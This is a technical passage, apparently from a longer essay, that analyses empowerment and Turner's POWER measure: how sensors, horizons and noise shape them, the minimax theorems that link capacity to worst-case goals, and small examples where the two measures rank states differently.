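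The experimenters' settings limited the largest values. The best sensors near the source reached 4.32 bits, which is log₂ 20. An agent can reach 41 cells in four steps, but the experimenters allowed only 20 sampling points. When they instead fixed a sensor with 16 readings and evolved the agent's movements, the values near the source stopped at 4 bits, which is log₂ 16. Allowing longer jumps brought the values at all six tested places to 4 bits. In general, a sensor that makes finer distinctions never lowers empowerment, so someone must also set a cap or penalty to keep a search for the best sensor from adding ever finer distinctions.

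### How a map becomes flat

A horizon that is too short hides important differences. In the middle of a sealed three-by-three-cell room, an agent has a 1-step empowerment of 2.32 bits, the same as on open floor. With two steps, it can reach 9 cells in the room and 13 on open floor, so its empowerment is lower in the room.

The horizon can also be too long. Salge and colleagues consider the 10 by 10 maze with a horizon of 100 steps, which is long enough for the agent to reach any cell from any other. Empowerment is then log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, in every cell. Because it is the same at dead ends and junctions, an agent that seeks empowerment has no reason to move.

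A very good sensor has the same effect. Suppose the sensor reads the agent's position and every action it has taken. Each of the 3,125 sequences of five actions then leads to a different reading, so empowerment is 11.61 bits in every cell. An agent in a sealed cell gets the same score, because its sensor records which walls it has walked into. The original definition allows this, since Klyubin and colleagues state that other variables the actions affect, including the agent's memory, may replace the final sensor reading.

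Salge and colleagues call the problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods who know and can do everything. The world therefore has no structure that matters to these gods, and they have to act through agents with limited powers. Salge and colleagues conclude that a useful empowerment map requires limits on both sensing and acting, but they call the choice of suitable limits an open research question.

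Klyubin and colleagues call the horizon the main free variable of the model and illustrate its effect with a hunting predator. The chase takes time and energy, which lowers the predator's empowerment in the short term, but a successful hunt lengthens its life and raises its empowerment in the long term. The predator should therefore rest if its horizon is short and hunt if it is long. They suggest that a long enough horizon would account for the pursuit of specific targets such as prey. In the maze, however, lengthening the horizon can remove every preference, at least in a small world where the agent can undo each move.

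In continuous worlds, the resolution and the limit on the agent's strength matter as well. Salge and colleagues describe an agent on a line that can move by 0.2 per step, with a sensor that rounds its position to the nearest whole number. At 1.5, the sensor reads 1 after a step to the left and 2 after a step to the right, so the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. At 1.0, it reads 1 after every step, so the agent has none. The line is the same everywhere, so the difference comes from the rounding. It is genuine if the agent's real sensor rounds this way, but an artefact if a programmer introduced the rounding for convenience.

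Changing the limit on action strength can reverse the ranking of two states by empowerment. In the Gaussian approximation with a noise variance of 1, suppose one state has a single direction with a squared gain of 9 and another has two directions with squared gains of 4 each. If the power limit P is 0.2, the first state has 0.74 bits of empowerment and the second has 0.49. If P is 4, the first has 2.60 bits and the second has 3.17. Salge and colleagues found this effect in a simulated pendulum. With a weak motor, the upright position had much higher empowerment than hanging down. With a stronger motor, a new ridge of high empowerment appeared around the hanging position, and the controller could stay there.

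### Four rooms and a dial

Suppose an agent can start in one of two places. The first is a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room, and the agent must go through one of them. The second is a locked booth containing only a dial with eight positions. The agent can set the dial to any position in one step, but it can't leave, and the dial isn't connected to anything.

If the outcome variable fully describes the agent's position and the dial's setting, empowerment can be calculated by counting the possible outcomes. The hall has four, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while the booth has eight, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore lets itself be locked in the booth.

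If the sensor reads only which room the agent is in, the hall still has 2 bits of empowerment, but the booth's falls to log₂ 1 = 0 bits because all eight settings of the dial give the same reading. This reverses the ranking, although the two places and the agent's possible actions are the same as before.

The other two settings can reverse the ranking too. If the sensor registers the dial only as "low" or "high", the booth has 1 bit and the hall ranks higher. If each of the four rooms leads to four more rooms, a horizon of two steps gives the hall 16 outcomes, or 4 bits. The booth stays at 3 bits, because the dial has eight positions however often the agent turns it.

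Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, builds this dependence into the definition by measuring empowerment relative to a chosen set of distinctions. Csaky also proves a limit on how much the choice can matter. If V is the full outcome and Ṽ is the part that the sensor registers, then

C(V) − C(Ṽ) ≤ max H(V | Ṽ)

The right-hand side is the most uncertainty about the full outcome that someone who knows the reading can still have. In the booth, that person could be unsure between eight equally likely positions, which is 3 bits of uncertainty and matches the actual loss. The limit guarantees a small loss when the sensor misses little, but it doesn't rule out a large one when the sensor misses what the agent controls.

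Choosing the outcome variable therefore has some of the same effects as choosing a prior over goals. To rank the two places by average success, a person has to decide how many of the possible goals concern the dial. Leaving the dial out of the sensor has the same effect on the ranking as giving those goals no weight, and a prior for POWER can also give them no weight.

Finer sensor resolution in one area gives that area more weight in the calculation. Suppose the sensor also distinguishes 13 spots within the fourth room, and the agent can choose a spot along with the door. The agent can now reach 16 outcomes from the hall, 13 of them in the fourth room, and the capacity-achieving distribution sends it there 13 times out of 16. A prior over goals would give that room more influence by including more goals about it.

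When every difference counts, the result depends on how finely the modeller describes the world. If the dial turns smoothly and the model distinguishes 800 positions, the booth scores 9.64 bits, more than any hall with fewer than 800 doors. Csaky calls such a thing a settable distractor, and proves that an agent rewarded for empowerment alone can spend its effort on a distractor of any size while a question that matters for its task stays unresolved. The proposed remedy is to count a controllable variable only if setting it improves the agent's later evidence about a target or changes its reward, which requires somebody to name the target or the reward. Measures that start from a list of goals also have a problem with influence that serves none of the goals listed.

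Choosing a sensor is not fully equivalent to choosing a goal prior, because a sensor can distinguish the first room from the second without ranking them. The designer only has to decide which differences might matter, which is easier than deciding which outcomes are good. This helps when the designer knows that an agent will need to get around but doesn't know where it will need to go. It doesn't help with the hall and the booth, where the whole dispute is about whether the dial matters.

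### Does the agent's body settle the choice?

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues illustrated the difficulty by asking whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The result differs only if the feeling in the hands counts as well as the visible page. They also imagined a neurosurgeon who notices that a person can make a particular neuron fire, though the person never perceives any effect and so never learns of this control.

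This is why they count only what the agent itself perceives. An animal already has particular eyes, ears and limbs, so a researcher measuring its empowerment doesn't have to choose them. On this view, the outcome variable is a fact about the agent for the researcher to discover. The reversal in the example above is then not a contradiction, because an occupant of the booth who can see or feel the dial is a different agent, with 3 bits of empowerment, from one who can't, who has 0 bits.

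Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, treat sensitivity to the agent's body as a requirement for any good measure of this kind. They imagine an explorer who finds the ruins of Machu Picchu and sees at once that humans built it, because the stairs and doors fit human bodies. In their simulations, empowerment-seeking agents with different bodies rebuild a world made of blocks in recognisably different ways, which could not happen if the measure ignored the body.

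This reply is strong for animals, and evolution makes it stronger. If useless senses disappear, as the evolutionary hypothesis holds, the remaining ones carry information. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that the structure of these senses may contain much of what evolution has "experienced" about dangerous disturbances. Anthony and colleagues write that evolution has selected the sensors and actuators of a successful agent, and that this suggests which states the agent should visit.

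But the same argument explains how goals still enter the measure. If an animal's senses register mainly the differences that affected its ancestors' survival and reproduction, a measure based on those senses gives weight to the same differences. The reply is right that no researcher chose this weighting, but it still reflects what mattered for a purpose. The body also doesn't settle every choice in the calculation. A reader's hands and eyes don't determine whether to use only the last sensor reading or everything felt while turning the page, or how many seconds ahead to look.

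The reply is much weaker for designed agents, because somebody has chosen the body. Salge and colleagues even recommend using this freedom by calculating an agent's empowerment with a location sensor alone, so that it concentrates on changing its location. This conveniently gives the agent a task, and it works because the choice of sensor carries information about what the designer wants.

One of the best-known demonstrations depends on what the sensor reads. Klyubin and colleagues simulated a cart with a pole hinged to its top and an agent that could push the cart either way. The agent always chose the push that led to the highest expected 10-step empowerment, and it kept the pole upright without any instruction to do so. The outcome variable was the pole's angle, sorted into 101 bins, and didn't include the cart's position. Once the pole leans too far, it falls whatever the agent does,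 so empowerment is zero even though the agent can still drive the cart along the track. If the sensor had also read the cart's position, an agent with a fallen pole would have kept some of its empowerment.

Measuring empowerment on a real robot also requires choosing a resolution. In the same paper, a robot dog tilted its head at random 1,000 times while an infrared sensor measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. Before calculating empowerment, the experimenters had to sort the tilts and the distances into bins, and they tried every combination from 2 to 15 bins for each. The results ranged from 0.52 to 2.03 bits, all from the same recorded data.

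Empowerment can mislead an outside observer who compares agents with different sensors. Suppose that two robots are equally good at pushing boxes, but only one has a sensor for them. Next to a box, the robot with the sensor can have up to 7.79 bits of empowerment over five steps, and the other has 5.93. These are the right figures for deciding where each robot should go if it seeks empowerment, but not for judging how much each could move the boxes. An owner of the boxes who relied on them for that would wrongly conclude that removing a robot's sensor makes it less able to push boxes.

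The observer can avoid this by using one outcome variable for all agents. Takahashi and Hayashi require the same resolution or noise model for all systems in a comparison. By default they use each agent's own observations as the outcome, but they allow the full state of the environment if a simulator provides it and researchers report using it. These conventions make the comparison consistent, but the observer still has to choose them and can't derive them from the agents' bodies when those differ.

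The 2005 definition deliberately disregards how much control an agent seems to have from a "god's eye view". For example, a worker might be able to open a sluice upstream of a town but never see or hear what happens below. If the outcome variable is what the worker perceives of the water, the worker has no empowerment over it. The people in the town would choose the water level in their streets as the variable because they don't want a flood.

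## Theorems that link empowerment to the worst-case goal

The formula for empowerment contains no goal, but its value equals a quantity defined by the worst-case goal an agent could face. Because that quantity depends only on the worst case, it requires no prior over goals.

### Capacity as a radius

Suppose an onlooker has to forecast an agent's outcome without knowing which action the agent will take. The forecast, or reference distribution, assigns a probability q(s′) to each outcome. If the outcomes of the agent's action actually follow a distribution p, the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the error of the forecast:

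D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s′) log₂ [p(s′) / q(s′)]

This is the average number of extra bits needed to record the outcomes in a code designed for q instead of p. It is zero if the forecast is right and infinite if the forecast gives zero probability to something that can happen. In the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, the number d for each action is the divergence of that action's outcomes from the current average.

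In the 1970s, Robert Gallager and Boris Ryabko proved that capacity is the smallest error the onlooker can guarantee:

C = min over q of [max over a of D(p(· | a) ‖ q)]

The onlooker announces a forecast, and an opponent then picks the action for which that forecast is worst. Suppose the onlooker is forecasting the door whose lever sticks half the time. If the forecast gives a 25% chance of an open door, the opponent leaves the lever alone, and the error is 0.415 bits. If it gives 10%, the opponent pulls the lever, and the error is 0.737 bits. At 20%, both actions give an error of 0.322 bits, which equals the door's capacity. Every other forecast has a larger worst-case error.

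If the agent chooses actions with any probabilities π(a), the average error of a forecast q is the mutual information between actions and outcomes plus the divergence of the average outcome distribution from q. This divergence is never negative, and the worst error is at least as large as the average. When π is the capacity-achieving distribution, the mutual information equals C, so no forecast can bring the worst error below C. The onlooker reaches C by forecasting the average outcome distribution under this π. If any action had a larger error, choosing it more often would raise the mutual information above C, its maximum.

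The result has a geometric reading, which *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) extends to a whole family of divergences. With three possible outcomes, every probability distribution is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each action gives one such point. Capacity is the radius of the smallest "ball" that contains all these points, and the best forecast is its centre. The ball is only an analogy, because the divergence from p to q usually differs from the divergence from q to p. But it explains why the capacity-achieving distribution often gives some actions zero probability. Only actions on the edge of the ball receive any probability, so removing an action well inside it would not change the capacity.

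### From forecasts to goals

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) replaced the onlooker with an agent that has to prepare for a goal it doesn't know yet. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* analyses algorithms that teach an agent a set of skills without a reward function. A skill is a policy z, and the outcome is a state the agent visits while following it. The state at time t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. These weights give each policy a long-run state distribution ρ(s), so its discounted reward is proportional to Σ ρ(s) r(s) for any reward function r.

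Their main theorem is an equation between the largest possible mutual information and a cost:

max over p(z) of I(s; z) = min over ρ of [max over r of K(ρ, r)]

K(ρ, r) = min over ρ* of [max over ρ⁺ of Σ ρ⁺(s) r(s) − Σ ρ*(s) r(s) + D(ρ* ‖ ρ)]

Here ρ, ρ* and ρ⁺ are all state distributions that the agent can achieve. The right-hand side describes a game in three moves:

1. The agent prepares by settling on a distribution ρ.
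2. An opponent who knows ρ picks a reward function r, with no limit on the size of the rewards.
3. The agent learns r and switches to a new distribution ρ*. It pays its regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best achievable distribution ρ⁺, and also an adaptation cost, which is the divergence of ρ* from ρ.

The agent's best preparation is the average state distribution of the skills that maximise the mutual information. The agent can produce this distribution by drawing one of those skills at random and following it.

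The proof has to show that the opponent can force the sum of the agent's regret and adaptation cost up to the largest divergence between ρ and any achievable distribution, but no higher. The sum can't go higher because the agent can always switch fully to ρ⁺, which gives it zero regret and an adaptation cost of D(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ).

To see that the opponent can force this payment, suppose first that the agent could adopt any distribution at all. Its best reply to r is then to make ρ*(s) proportional to ρ(s)e^r(s), at a total cost of

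Σ ρ⁺(s) r(s) − ln Σ ρ(s) e^r(s)

The opponent picks the achievable distribution ρ⁺ that is farthest from ρ and sets r(s) = ln [ρ⁺(s)/ρ(s)]. The second term becomes zero, and the first becomes D(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ). Where ρ⁺ is zero, the formula gives a reward of negative infinity, which the opponent can approximate with arbitrarily large negative rewards. Limiting the agent to achievable distributions cannot lower its loss. The best preparation is therefore the ρ that minimizes the largest divergence D(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ) over all achievable ρ⁺, and by Gallager and Ryabko's result this minimum equals the capacity.

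A world with two rooms is a convenient test case. Suppose the agent can divide its time between them in any proportion and prepares by giving each room half. The opponent then offers a reward of R for one room and nothing for the other. The proof uses natural logarithms, so the penalties are in nats (1 bit is ln 2, or about 0.693, nats).

| Reward R | Time in the rewarded room | Regret | Adaptation cost | Total |
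|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.269 | 0.111 | 0.380 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.142 | 0.502 | 0.645 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 0.000 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The total is ln 2 − ln(1 + e^−R), which approaches ln 2 as the reward grows, matching the expected capacity of 1 bit. An agent that prepared by spending 80% of its time in one room would do worse, because the opponent would reward the other room and raise the total towards ln 5, or 1.609 nats.

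The table also shows that the capacity in this theorem is a loss, so more capacity means a larger loss in the worst case. When the stakes are high, almost all of that loss is the penalty for changing behaviour, and almost none is forgone reward. An agent in a sealed cell has no capacity and loses nothing, whatever the goal, because regret compares it only with the best it could do in that cell. The theorem therefore identifies a good preparation for an agent in a given situation, but gives the agent no reason to look for a situation with more empowerment.

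### How this capacity differs from n-step empowerment

Eysenbach and colleagues measure the capacity from policies, which can respond to events, to a state visited at a random time. The 2005 definition instead uses fixed action sequences and the state after exactly n steps. The two measures can give different values. Suppose an agent starts in a lobby and must leave through one of two doors, which lead to separate rooms where it stays forever. Its one-step empowerment is 1 bit. If γ is 0.9, the lobby accounts for 10% of the agent's weighted time under every policy. One observation in ten then carries no information about the policy, so the capacity is 0.9 bits.

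The argument still works for n-step empowerment. The proof needs only a set of distributions that the agent can mix by randomising, and action sequences provide one. The goals are then rewards that depend only on the final outcome, such as being in a certain cell after five steps. Staying dry on the way there counts as such a goal only if the final sensor reading also records whether the agent got wet.

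### The goals that the best skills miss

Eysenbach and colleagues show that, for many goals, an agent cannot simply learn the skills with the largest mutual information, wait for the goal and then use the best of them, although the theorem might suggest otherwise. The achievable state distributions form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. Every reward function has an optimal policy at some corner, and every corner is optimal for some reward function. The skills that receive positive probability all lie at corners, so each is the best policy for some goal.

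But there are few skills, at most |S|, where |S| is the number of states. All the skills must have the same divergence from their average distribution. That distribution has |S| − 1 free numbers, and the common divergence is one more unknown, which makes |S| unknowns. Each skill adds an equation, so there can be no more than |S| skills. The bound assumes that the corners do not happen to lie on a common "circle", where all points have the same divergence from the average. A polytope can have as many as |A|^|S| corners, where |A| is the number of actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, there can be 1,048,576 corners but at most 10 skills. In one of the three-state worlds that Eysenbach and colleagues computed, only two skills received any probability. In another of their examples, the skills covered three of the six corners, whether mutual information was measured with states alone or with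 states and actions together.

For example, a traveller at a station can take one of two trains. One goes to the city and the other to the mountains, but each has a 10% chance of being diverted to the coast. The traveller's empowerment is 0.9 bits. Now a third train is added, which goes to the coast half the time and to the city or the mountains a quarter of the time each. Its divergence from the reference distribution (45% city, 45% mountains, 10% coast) is 0.74 bits. Because this is below 0.9, the capacity-achieving distribution gives the new train zero probability, and the traveller's empowerment stays at 0.9 bits. However, the new train raises the traveller's best chance of reaching the coast from 10% to 50%.

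### What takes the place of the goal prior

The theorem does not assign probabilities to goals, but it makes three other assumptions. The first is that the opponent may choose any reward function on the outcome variable and none on anything else. In the booth with the dial, the opponent can choose goals about the dial only if the sensor reads it, so assuming the worst-case goal does not help us choose the outcome variable.

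The size of the rewards also matters. A working lamp switch has a capacity of 1 bit. A panel of 1,000 buttons and 1,000 lamps, where each button lights its own lamp 30% of the time and otherwise one of the other lamps at random, has a capacity of 2.11 bits. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the worst-case loss for the switch is 0.380 nats, as in the first row of the table. For the panel it is at most 0.299, because an agent that prepares by lighting all lamps equally often and never adapts can't lose more than that. Limiting the rewards therefore ranks the switch above the panel, even though the panel has the higher capacity. One advantage of unlimited rewards is that nobody has to decide how much reward a nat of adaptation is worth, because changing this exchange rate multiplies every state's loss by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

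The third assumption is that the agent's penalty for adapting is exactly the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Eysenbach and colleagues justify this penalty on the grounds that it can stop an agent from relying too heavily on a few noisy samples of the reward, and that it corresponds to one step of natural gradient descent, a learning method, applied directly to the state distribution. They call this learner idealised and somewhat unrealistic. Their model leaves out that a real agent adjusts the parameters of a policy and has to explore to find out how each adjustment changes the states it visits.

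The connection to capacity comes mostly from this choice of cost. Under almost any measure of cost, an opponent with unlimited rewards can raise them until the agent switches fully to the best distribution. The worst-case cost is then the distance, by that measure, to the farthest achievable distribution. If the cost is the sum of squared differences between probabilities, the result is the squared radius of an ordinary ball. This is 0.5 for the lamp switch and 0.09 for the panel, so the switch again scores higher. The logarithm in the divergence makes 1,000 unreliable options count for more than two reliable ones.

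Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, prove minimax theorems for a broad class of such losses, each with its own counterpart of entropy. They take no position on whether anyone should plan for the worst case, and warn that all minimax approaches have problems. One worry is that the worst-case goal may be very unusual. *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) describes a partial answer from data compression, where Neri Merhav and Meir Feder proved that the code with the best worst-case performance is also close to the best for most sources. But "most" is measured by the weights of the capacity-achieving distribution, so the theorem addresses the worry only for people who accept those weights.

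### The least favourable prior

These weights can be interpreted through a game that Grünwald and Dawid describe. A Decision Maker chooses the reference distribution, Nature chooses the true one, and the Decision Maker's loss is the divergence between them. Nature may randomise, and its best strategy is the capacity-achieving distribution, which maximises the mutual information. Statisticians call such a strategy a least favourable prior because, of all Nature's strategies, it gives the highest expected loss to a Decision Maker who knows which strategy Nature is using.

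Each action or policy that the capacity-achieving distribution uses is the best one for some goal, so its probability can also serve as that goal's probability. Suppose goals arrive with these probabilities and the agent switches fully to the best action for each. If the agent has prepared as well as possible, its average adaptation cost is the mutual information. Empowerment is then the highest average adaptation cost that any goal prior could produce. For the sticking lever, the least favourable prior gives 60% probability to goals that call for leaving the lever alone and 40% to goals that call for pulling it.

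Empowerment can therefore be read as an average over goals. Nobody has to supply the prior over those goals, because the maximisation produces a different one in each state, whereas POWER uses the same prior in all states. On open floor, the prior assigns probability 1/5 to each of five target cells. In the corner, it assigns 1/3 to each of the three cells the agent can reach in one step, and zero to every other cell. At the station with three trains, it gives no weight to travellers who want to go to the coast. These probabilities depend entirely on what the agent can do, so they don't indicate what anyone is likely to want.

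A defender of empowerment could point out that statisticians have proposed this kind of prior for representing ignorance, but their proposal relies on many observations. *Iterative Markov Chain Monte Carlo Computation of Reference Priors and Minimax Risk* (2013) explains the link. José Bernardo proposed in 1979 to find a "reference prior", which is meant to encode as little prior knowledge as possible, by maximising the mutual information between an unknown quantity and the data, in the limit of more and more observations. With few observations, the maximising prior is a peculiar form of ignorance. For a coin of unknown bias that will be tossed once, it assigns probability one half to a coin that always lands heads, one half to a coin that always lands tails, and zero to a fair coin. Grünwald and Dawid note that such priors are typically discrete even when the unknown quantity is continuous,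 and that in regular problems they approach a smooth prior only as the number of observations grows. An agent in a given state usually acts once and gets one outcome, so empowerment corresponds to the case with few observations.

### When one state is better for every goal

Some states can be compared without a prior or a worst case. Suppose the agent can produce from state t every outcome distribution it can produce from state s, perhaps by choosing between actions at random. Then t is at least as good as s for every goal that concerns the outcome, because the agent can get the same results from t as from s. Its empowerment is also at least as high in t, since any ball that contains all the outcome distributions of t also contains those of s.

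Nasser (2017), in *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels*, proves that the reverse holds for goals. In Nasser's version, a player sees a symbol, chooses an input to a noisy channel and receives a payoff that depends on the symbol and the output. If the symbol tells the player which goal to pursue, the player is in the position of an agent with many possible goals. One channel allows at least as high an average payoff as another under every payoff function exactly when it can produce every output distribution that the other can, whether by choosing an input or by randomizing over inputs. If s offers a distribution outside the set for t, a flat surface can separate that distribution from the set, and this surface defines a reward function for which s is better.

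The reverse does not hold for empowerment. The station with three trains has 0.9 bits of empowerment, and a small halt where the only train always goes to the coast has none. But a traveller who wants to reach the coast has a 50% chance from the station and is certain to get there from the halt. Empowerment also does not always reflect the inclusion ordering. Adding the third train improved the station for some goals and made it worse for none, but empowerment stayed the same.

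Nasser compares the theorem to a 1950s result by David Blackwell and others about the value of information. Blackwell's ordering concerns someone who uses a channel's output to make a decision. If one channel is a copy of another with extra noise added to its output, it is no more useful for any decision. In Nasser's ordering, the noise enters at the input instead, as it would if the agent's hand trembled on the buttons. Both are special cases of an ordering that Shannon introduced. *Comparison of Channels* (2016) explains this for Blackwell's ordering in its overview.

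Neither action noise nor sensor noise can raise capacity, but they affect an agent with goals in the world very differently. Action noise limits what the agent can bring about. Sensor noise limits only what it perceives, so an agent that already knows which action it needs loses nothing from it.

Inclusion holds when the agent gains an action, or when its horizon lengthens and it can use the extra step to wait, but it usually fails between two places on a grid. Open floor has more one-step empowerment than a corner, but an agent in the corner can stay there, and an agent several cells away can't reach it in one step. Inclusion also fails in Tarsney's choice between going up and going down. Going up leads to a single lottery, which gives the first outcome a probability of 1/2. Going down leads to two lotteries, and no mixture of them gives that outcome more than 1/3. Those two lotteries are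 not mixtures of the single one either, so inclusion ranks neither action above the other. Any measure that gives every state a single number has to rank such pairs or score them as equal, and for some goal the ranking will be wrong.

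## Empowerment and POWER compared on the same small environments

Empowerment and POWER rank states identically when every action has a certain and permanent outcome, but their rankings can differ when outcomes are noisy or when the agent makes several choices in a row.

### The definition of POWER

Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, defined POWER for an agent that acts as well as possible for whatever goal it has. The paper later gained co-authors and became *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. For a state s, the definition reads:

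POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

The average is over the reward functions R in the goal prior. V(s) is the optimal value of s under R, the largest total reward the agent can collect from s onward. The total is discounted at a rate γ between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps ahead adds γᵗ times its size.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it is now. A reward of 1 at every later step adds up to γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front rescales this sum to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of future rewards, on the same scale as the rewards.

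When rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER is 1/2 at a dead end and 2/3 at a fork where the agent can move to either of two states and stay there. Empowerment is 0 bits at the dead end and 1 bit at the fork. POWER is above zero at the dead end because an agent with no choice still collects rewards.

Turner also compares this fork with a state where the agent has to wait one step and then has a choice of three. The wait reduces the second state's POWER to 1/2 + γ/4, which exceeds the fork's 2/3 only if γ is above 2/3. The empowerment ranking also changes, depending on the horizon. The agent at the fork has 1 bit at any horizon, while the waiting agent has 0 bits with a horizon of one step and 1.58 bits with two or more.

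POWER depends on the distribution of rewards, even among distributions that treat all states alike. If each state independently has a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, the waiting agent has the higher POWER when γ exceeds 0.53.

### Permanent outcomes without noise

Suppose each action leads straight to an outcome that lasts forever. The discount rate then cancels out, and POWER is the average reward of the best outcome within reach. With n reachable outcomes and independent uniform rewards, the chance that all n rewards are below x is xⁿ. The average of the largest reward is the area under 1 − xⁿ between 0 and 1:

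POWER = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

Empowerment in this world is log₂ n. Empowerment and POWER both grow with n, so they rank states the same way. This also holds for any other prior that draws each reward independently from one distribution, as long as the rewards can vary, because an extra draw raises the average value of the largest reward.

| Reachable outcomes | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
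| 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.800 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.889 |
| 32 | 5 | 0.970 |

Empowerment and POWER use different scales, so they can favour different choices when an agent has to gamble. Suppose one door leads to a room with four outcomes. Behind a second door, a coin toss sends the agent either to a room with 32 outcomes or to a dead end. An agent that maximises expected empowerment, like the one that balanced the pole in the simulation by Klyubin and colleagues, takes the second door, because its average empowerment is 2.5 bits, compared with 2 bits for the first. An agent that maximises expected POWER takes the first door, where expected POWER is 0.800, compared with 0.735 for the second.

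A different prior makes the connection exact. The later version of Turner's paper allows any bounded distribution of rewards, so we can assume that the agent wants exactly one of N outcomes, each equally likely, with a reward of 1 for that outcome and 0 for the others. POWER is then the share of these goals that the agent can attain, which is n/N. Empowerment is the logarithm of n, so in this simple kind of world it equals the logarithm of POWER plus log N, which is the same for every state.

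Empowerment and POWER can both favor a path that is worse for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe a small world in which one path leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, for γ close to 1 and uniform rewards. The second path is still the best one for two thirds of the reward functions, because the first would be a detour for them. The two POWER values correspond to three and two permanent outcomes, so with a long enough horizon, an agent that seeks empowerment would also take the first path, which is best for only a third of the reward functions.

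### Success rates and capacity under noise

Now suppose action a leads to outcome g with probability P(g | a), and the agent then stays there. If it wants one of N outcomes, it picks the action with the best chance of producing that outcome. POWER is the average of these best chances:

POWER = (1/N) Σ max over a of P(g | a), summed over the outcomes g

An agent whose actions make no difference succeeds 1/N of the time on average. So N times POWER is the factor by which an agent's influence raises its average success.

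The logarithm of this factor was already known in computer security as maximal leakage. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) study eavesdroppers who observe a side channel, such as the timing of somebody's keystrokes, to guess a secret connected to it. They define maximal leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor, over all such secrets, by which the observation can raise the chance of a correct guess. They prove that it equals log₂ Σ max P(y | x), summed over the possible observations y, with the maximum over all inputs x that can occur. If x is the action and y the outcome, this is log₂(N × POWER).

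Maximal leakage is never smaller than capacity. Let Z be N times POWER, and suppose a forecast gives each outcome g a probability of max P(g | a)/Z, where the maximum is over actions. No action then makes any outcome more than Z times as likely as the forecast does, so the forecast's error is at most log₂ Z for every action. Capacity is the smallest worst-case error any forecast can guarantee, so it can't exceed log₂ Z, which is the maximal leakage. Heitzig and Potham prove the same inequality for a fully rational agent that acts once, and the supplement to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) contains a version of this argument.

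The faulty lamp switch with a 10% error rate has a capacity of 0.531 bits. An agent that wants the lamp on or off succeeds 90% of the time, so N times POWER is 1.8, and the logarithm of that, the leakage, is 0.848 bits. The gap is much smaller for the switch that flashes red whenever it fails, which has a capacity of 0.9 bits and a leakage of 0.926 bits. Without noise, capacity and leakage are equal.

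When influence is weak, leakage is many times larger than capacity. A switch that works 60% of the time raises its user's chance of success from 50% to 60%, which is 0.263 bits of leakage but only 0.029 bits of capacity. The ratio grows without limit as the switch gets closer to useless, and Issa and colleagues use this to prove that no multiple of mutual information is an upper bound on leakage. It grows because a small shift in the odds raises success in proportion to the shift, but raises capacity only in proportion to the square of the shift. An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore treat slight influence as almost worthless, even where a slight improvement in the odds matters to somebody.

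### Two machines that the measures rank differently

Suppose two machines each deliver one of three prizes. The first machine has two buttons. One gives the first prize 90% of the time and the second prize 10% of the time, and the other does the reverse. The second machine has three buttons, one for each prize. Each button delivers its own prize 65% of the time and each of the other two 17.5% of the time.

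| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 0.531 | 0.301 |
| POWER, one prize wanted | 0.600 | 0.650 |
| Logarithm of N times POWER (bits) | 0.848 | 0.963 |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 0.633 | 0.619 |

The first machine has higher empowerment, but the second gives a higher average chance of getting the wanted prize. The first machine never delivers the third prize, so it is useless for one goal in three, and capacity includes no penalty for this. The second machine spreads its errors over two other prizes, which loses a lot of information but leaves a fair chance of success for every goal.

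The last row shows that the disagreement also depends on the prior. Under independent uniform rewards, POWER agrees with empowerment, because someone who can't have the best prize may still get a good one. But the two measures can also disagree under uniform rewards. If the second machine's buttons work 70% of the time, its POWER is 0.638, which is higher than the first machine's, but its empowerment is still lower, at 0.404 bits.

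Empowerment and the logarithm of N times POWER are the two ends of one scale. *Sibson α-Mutual Information and Its Variational Representations* (2024) describes a family of information measures with a parameter α, where α = 1 gives ordinary mutual information and infinite α gives maximal leakage. If we maximise each measure over the action probabilities and use the original 65% machine, the first machine ranks higher up to an α of about 5, and the second ranks higher beyond that. Ranking the two machines therefore requires choosing a value of α.

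Neither machine can imitate the other, no matter how its user randomises between buttons. If one could, it would score at least as high on both empowerment and POWER. The two measures can therefore rank two one-step choices in opposite orders only if some goals favour one choice and some favour the other. Here, the first machine is better for a person who wants the first prize, and the second is better for a person who wants the third.

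Issa and colleagues give a similar reversal, which they credit to the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, but it concerns mutual information with a fixed input distribution. In its smallest version, there are two keypads with 256 codes each. On the first, 32 codes each have their own effect and the other 224 all do the same thing. On the second, there are four different effects, each shared by 64 codes. Someone who enters codes at random conveys 1.17 bits through the first keypad and 2 bits through the second, while the leakage is 5.04 bits for the first and 2 bits for the second. The reversal disappears when we compare capacities, because neither keypad has any noise and so capacity equals leakage. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore also prefers the first keypad. The two machines with prizes are different because their noise remains even when the user chooses the best button probabilities.

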